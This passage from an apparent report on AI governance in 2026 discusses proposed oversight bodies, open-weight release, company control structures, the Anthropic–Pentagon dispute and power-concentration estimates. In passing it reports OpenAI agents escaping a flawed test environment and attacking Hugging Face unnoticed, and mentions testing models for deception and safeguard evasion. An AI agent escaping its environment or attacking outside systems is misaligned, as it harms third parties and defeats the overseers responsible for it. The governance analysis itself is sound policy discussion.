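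Labs would at first share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". The body would test for skill in cyberattacks and biology, for deception and for attempts to get around safeguards, and federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with national security. Thirty days is a maximum, so a lab could submit a model a week before launch and still comply. The review also covers only models that are due for release, so a company could use an unreleased model for months, even to build the next one, without having to submit it. This is a large gap, because Hassabis himself lists recursive self-improvement among the coming dangers.

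He wrote that once the tests proved "effective and robust", "formalisation could quickly follow", and a frontier model would then have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. He gave no date and did not say who would judge the tests. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. Kahn added that rules for the US market would not stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own military, and would do little about a foreign open-weight model, since people could still download one that had failed the tests.

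The most far-reaching clause would let the body coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". This partly addresses the problem Hassabis described in Davos, because rivals could use the body to agree on a slowdown that none of them will undertake alone. But he does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, whether a lab could refuse, or how anyone would detect cheating.

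### Who appoints, who pays and who can overrule

Hassabis wrote that the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, describing a board with an independent majority that would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He has not said who would choose the experts. Their independence would be doubtful if the labs chose them, and the White House might value loyalty over knowledge. The Trump administration had already replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Kahn reported that the next director resigned after about three months.

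Most of the money would come from industry, because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compared this to credit-rating agencies, which take fees from the companies whose debt they rate and lost much of the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what "safe" means. They also want each company to commit money and access, including to unreleased systems, for several years so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

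Hassabis proposed federal oversight of the body but didn't name an agency. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a version that would put the body under the SEC. The president nominates the SEC's commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and Congress can change the law they work under. The body would therefore be accountable to American voters, though only indirectly. It would not be accountable to people in other countries, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups.

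### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Critics can point to FINRA's record. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, counted at least 13 that deserved the label. The technology analyst Carmi Levy called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap".

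Hassabis included safeguards. The exemption for smaller developers partly addresses the fear that big companies want rules only they can afford, though a start-up that reached the frontier would face the full cost. Labs would help write the first tests, but the body would later develop its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass them. He also wanted outside auditors.

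These measures protect the quality of the tests better than they protect the decision about whether to block a model. Even if a well-designed test shows that a model is dangerous, a board that depends on the labs for money may hesitate to block it. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* asks whether a body funded by the labs could ever tell them to stop. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all welcomed the proposal within a week. Their support makes the body easier to create, but it also suggests that they don't expect it to hurt their companies, since companies seldom welcome a regulator that they think will.

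Hassabis's essay does not use the word "democracy" or mention legislatures or elections. He named cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control as risks, but not a company or government using AI to escape the public's control. He wrote that questions about values and the economy "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", but he placed them after the technical problems. By the time those problems are solved, the owners of the systems may have settled some of these questions in practice. The philosophers and social scientists in his proposed CERN-style project have no seats on the board he described in July.

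In August Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the development of Google's Gemini models (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Hassabis replied that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

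A month later Hassabis sounded more wary of legislation. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese account of his Wall Street Journal interview, reported that he expected AGI in two to three years. He also said it was wrong to regulate something people did not yet fully understand, because bad rules do more harm than no rules. A voluntary body that keeps revising its tests fits that view, but a mandatory test is a regulation. If his forecast is right, a long voluntary stage could take up most of the time left before AGI.

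### Zuckerberg: spread power by giving the models away

Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) recounts that Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014. Ten years later, Zuckerberg argued that no company should be able to keep the best AI to itself.

Mark Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", accompanied Llama 3.1, a large model whose weights Meta published. He wrote that open release would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Anyone could run the model on their own machines, adapt it and keep their data private, and no supplier could later change the terms. He thought closing models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive, and would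 mainly deprive universities, start-ups and small businesses of access.

Washington's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models strengthened part of this argument, because nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded.

The permanence of open release is also the main objection to it. A developer can withdraw a hosted model or ban a dangerous user, but it cannot recall published weights, and a skilled user can train the safeguards out of them. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models might have serious biological and nuclear capabilities, beyond any government's control. He added that future closed models would be dangerous too.

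Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that large institutions with more computing power would use the same models to restrain small bad actors. This is plausible for cybersecurity, where defenders can find and repair flaws before an attack. In July 2026, according to a headline in Kahn's newsletter, Hugging Face said it had turned to a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because the guardrails on American models had hindered its defense. The argument is much weaker for biology, because a hospital system with a better model still needs months to make and distribute a vaccine, and an attacker would need to succeed only once.

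Open release also spreads the use of AI more evenly than control over it. Running a frontier model takes costly chips, and the publisher decides whether to release another. A government can also support open release without holding democratic values. Kahn reported that in July 2026 Xi Jinping presented China as a champion of open-source AI and offered its technology to developing countries. Those countries could keep the models they had downloaded but would depend on Chinese companies for the next version.

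Zuckerberg's commitment to open release was limited from the start. He wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI. In July 2025 he published another letter, "Personal Superintelligence", in which he promised everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with rivals who wanted superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work". But he now wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

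In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory. It kept the weights private, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Meta still promises people personal control, as when Alexandr Wang objected in November to handing society over to AI. But a personal assistant that runs on Meta's servers gives its user far less independence than a downloaded model, because Meta can change it or take it away.

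### Musk: let no single developer win

Elon Musk's remedy is competition. When he and Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015, he told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have "AI superpower". In 2023 he founded xAI as what he called a "third option" beside Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so he would build it himself.

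Rivals can check one another. If one company censors its model or raises its prices, customers and staff can leave, though a dominant developer would find it easier to keep them. Nolan reported that Google lost Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

But competition also produces the race that Hassabis blames for the lack of caution. Musk has helped start two labs to counter existing ones, and each gave the other labs another reason to hurry. Competition may also end if one lab's AI begins improving itself too quickly for others to catch up. Even if several companies remain level, the public can choose between them only as customers and cannot overrule any of them.

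Musk's own position clearly illustrates the last problem. He runs Tesla, which makes cars and robots, and SpaceX, which operates the Starlink satellite network. His AI company bought the social network X in 2025, and SpaceX bought the AI company in February 2026. OpenAI or Google may keep him from dominating AI models, but neither competes with him in all of these businesses, and he can use his strength in one to help the others. His co-founders at OpenAI raised the same problem in their 2017 emails. Having many rivals limits a company's power over the market but not what its owner can do inside it.

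By late 2026 Musk no longer relied on competition alone. He had founded two companies to oppose Hassabis's laboratory, but he called Hassabis's plan "a thoughtful framework overall", and in September he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Both plans would put outside limits on xAI, but Musk has not said which decisions about the company he would let anyone else overrule.

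## Whether the companies themselves are accountable

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have all asked for some outside authority over frontier labs. Until one exists, who can overrule a company's leaders depends largely on the company's own structure. A company is accountable only if someone can dismiss its head or stop a dangerous release, and democratic accountability also requires that the public have some power over that person.

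### OpenAI

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 they fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and other investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about AI safety.

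The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out, because a company that depends on a few hundred researchers cannot survive losing them all. Altman turned out to be accountable to his employees, many of whom were about to sell stakes in the company at a high price.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a 26% stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the plan, so OpenAI accepted conditions from both. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the conditions would protect the charity's assets, put safety first and keep OpenAI in California (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

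Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with Bonta, the Foundation appoints and removes every director of the company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special share lets the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sells its whole stake.

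These are stronger powers than the 2023 board had over releases, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website. The two who don't are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for adding such a director. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Altman or someone he designates still makes the initial decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

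The public can best influence this structure through the attorneys general of Delaware and California, because voters elect them. Both have used their powers since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Delaware subpoenaed the company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued, alleging in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from advancing its frontier models (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*).

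This is democratic accountability, but the officials acted only after the harm, and a lawsuit can take years.

### Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, and it relies on a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as independent and financially disinterested. The trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders, including Amodei, jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, which lets them choose the other three directors.

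Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. The buyers gained a claim on profits but little power. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, and ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%, which is too little to elect a director against the founders. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Selling more stock will not dilute the founders' majority.

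This protects Anthropic from shareholders who might put profit ahead of safety. Its financial commitments can still put it under commercial pressure. Zinner puts them at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing as an admission that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants the law to limit the speed of that process.

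The trust's directors could in principle dismiss Amodei, since they form a majority of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees themselves have no authority over daily management, so they could stop a release only by persuading or replacing directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending such decisions to the board.

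The trustees fill vacancies by majority vote, and nobody outside the trust elects them. They serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah (a global health expert), Ben Bernanke (a former chairman of the Federal Reserve), Richard Fontaine (a national security expert) and Christopher Stubbs (a physicist), and one seat was empty. Frazier called relying on such a small group "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

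Employees also have a formal role. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and put the matter to a staff vote, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explained. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will really run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. Anthropic's charter thus gives employees some of the power that OpenAI's staff used informally in 2023.

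### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no comparable trust or foundation above it. It belongs to Alphabet, whose management can replace DeepMind's head or hold back a model, and whose board can replace the management. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes, so together they can outvote all other shareholders when Alphabet elects its board. They hold this majority through shares that carry ten votes each, while other shares carry one vote or none.

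The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure before Google ended the talks. Hassabis now proposes an outside standards body for the whole industry, but nothing in Alphabet's structure would oblige the company to obey that body unless its rules had the force of law.

| Company (December 2026) | Who can remove its head | Who can stop a release | Who chooses those people |
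|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | Altman or his delegate; the Foundation's safety committee | The Foundation, under conditions from two elected attorneys general |
| Anthropic | The company's board | Management, under the board | The trust elects four directors and the founders three; trustees pick their successors |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet's management and board | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding most votes |

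Governments can also overrule all three companies under ordinary law. The US government did so with its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, but it did not explain why, so even American voters had little basis for judging whether it used the power well.

### Experiments in public input

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried asking the public more directly. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in "Democratic Inputs to AI". Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners tested methods such as holding online discussions between people who disagreed and turning participants' views on difficult cases into rules for a chatbot. OpenAI later formed a team to continue the work, but it had said from the start that the experiments would not bind its decisions.

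"Collective Constitutional AI", also from 2023, came closer to changing a model. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for Claude's constitution, the document that guides the model's training. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's set put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained a small model on each set. The two models performed about equally well, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in a standard test. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to Claude's actual constitution.

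The experiments therefore produced useful advice, and in Anthropic's case a small lasting change. In both, the company chose the question and kept the final decision. Lovely dismisses such exercises as little more than "market research". In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to the constitution, but said he would not do it now because legislation is so slow. Legislation is too slow for a document that Anthropic revises as its models change, but it could still set a few principles that the company is not allowed to change on its own.

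### Consent and enforcement

Lovely's main complaint is that nobody asked the public whether to build the technology, and it would remain even if the companies took all of the public's advice on how to adjust it. He asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who developed nuclear weapons first and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) similarly accuses the companies of talking about democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent.

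The leaders of AI companies say AI could replace most human labour or threaten human survival, which the inventors of the internet did not expect of their work. Those stakes give the public a much stronger claim to decide beforehand on AI than on electricity or the internet, which nobody voted on, even if legislatures can restrict AI whenever they like. A referendum in one country would not bind the rest, which limits what a vote could achieve but hardly justifies never holding one.

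Karpf makes a separate argument, about enforcement. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he argues, evaluators would work beside far better-paid staff with the same skills, and many would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were judging. He expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on its client Enron.

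A White House agreement illustrates his concern. On 29 September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that left audits to their own boards. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that it named no public authority to receive reports or punish anyone. Nolan (2026) adds in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Evaluators who can neither publish their findings nor compel a response can only advise.

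### What the companies can reply

The leaders can point out that they have asked for binding rules. Amodei's November outline would make embedded evaluators compulsory and let the government block risky training, which addresses much of Karpf's argument about legal force, though not his worry about pay. Karpf's claim that Amodei supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage seems too harsh, because the proposed law could stop Anthropic's own training. The companies could also become more accountable without waiting for Congress by letting a public body appoint some of the Foundation's directors or some of the trustees, but none of them has proposed this.

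They can also argue that if careful companies stay out, worse actors will build the technology instead. OpenAI began partly for this reason, with Google as the feared rival. The argument has some force, because one company staying out would not stop the others. But each founder in turn decided for himself that his company was the careful one. At most, the argument justifies joining the race, which a company could do while leaving the final decision to someone else.

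The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) gives a more developed defence in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He proposes that one or more corporations build AGI under government rules and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including rival powers. Some shares might carry more votes than others, though he would ideally spread both profits and votes widely. The host government could still block unsafe products but would promise not to seize the company. Foreign owners would have a reason to support the project rather than race against it.

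Bostrom challenges the assumption that a government project would be more representative. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so a nationalised American project would exclude the other 95.8%. He compares such a project with stock ownership using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership, still very unequal but slightly less so. He adds that even American control might be nominal, since only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project.

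The comparison is useful against the idea that nationalising AI would make it answer to humanity, but it relies on the assumption that owning shares in a company means controlling it. Anthropic's listing gave new shareholders a large part of the company but no power to elect even one director. Even with equal votes per share, a billionaire would outvote millions of poor people. Bostrom admits that people in low-income countries would each have very little influence, and he suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them. His stronger claim is the practical one that there is no fair global institution to use instead of the companies that already exist.

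### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the American government fought over which of them should set limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations it wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

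Amodei refused to give way. In February Donald Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. The designation barred its products from Defense Department work, including contractors' work.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Altman said the deal ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and he urged the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. Critics noticed that OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI then added more explicit language on surveillance, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The two companies named similar limits, but OpenAI relied much more on existing law to define them. This difference matters because the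 law may permit some forms of mass surveillance that only AI makes practical, as Amodei had pointed out in January.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, the supply chain risk designation made under the other power (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

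The Pentagon can claim to defend democracy because voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress makes the law that governs them. Amodei is unelected, so if a supplier like his could forbid lawful military operations, or quietly build a refusal into software the army depends on, a private company would hold a veto over elected officials. The judge's fear should concern anyone who worries about companies escaping government control.

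Anthropic can reply that elected governments may abuse AI too, as Amodei has warned. The company's two limits were meant to protect the voters who give the government its authority. Companies are also ordinarily free to refuse to sell a product for certain uses, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else, as it did.

Both sides acted within their rights on the contract itself. The designation is harder to defend because it went beyond ending a purchase and restricted what other companies could use for Pentagon work. Congress could have decided whether the armed forces may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Instead, a company and a department negotiated that question in a contract, and judges then reviewed the government's retaliation.

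### How likely is a takeover by a company?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a rough estimate of about 23% for the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies account for about 8 of those 23 percentage points. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the estimates in its newsletter in November 2026.

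Heads of government are involved in more than half of the total. The author thinks the most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI or the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. The author considers a company acting alone less likely to succeed, because its government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. The author, who does not run an AI company, ranks the threats in a similar order to Amodei, who also placed companies below governments.

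The figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. They leave out futures in which people lose control to the AI. One author estimated them by combining direct guesses with a simple model whose inputs were also guesses, and gave wide ranges. Nobody can check them against past cases, so the ordering of the routes and the reasons for it are more informative than the percentages.

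The main reason for the low company figure holds only if the government can tell what a lab is doing. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, and the authorities learned of it even later. The 8% also excludes cases in which a company's leader helps a president take power, although the president could not take power that way without the company.
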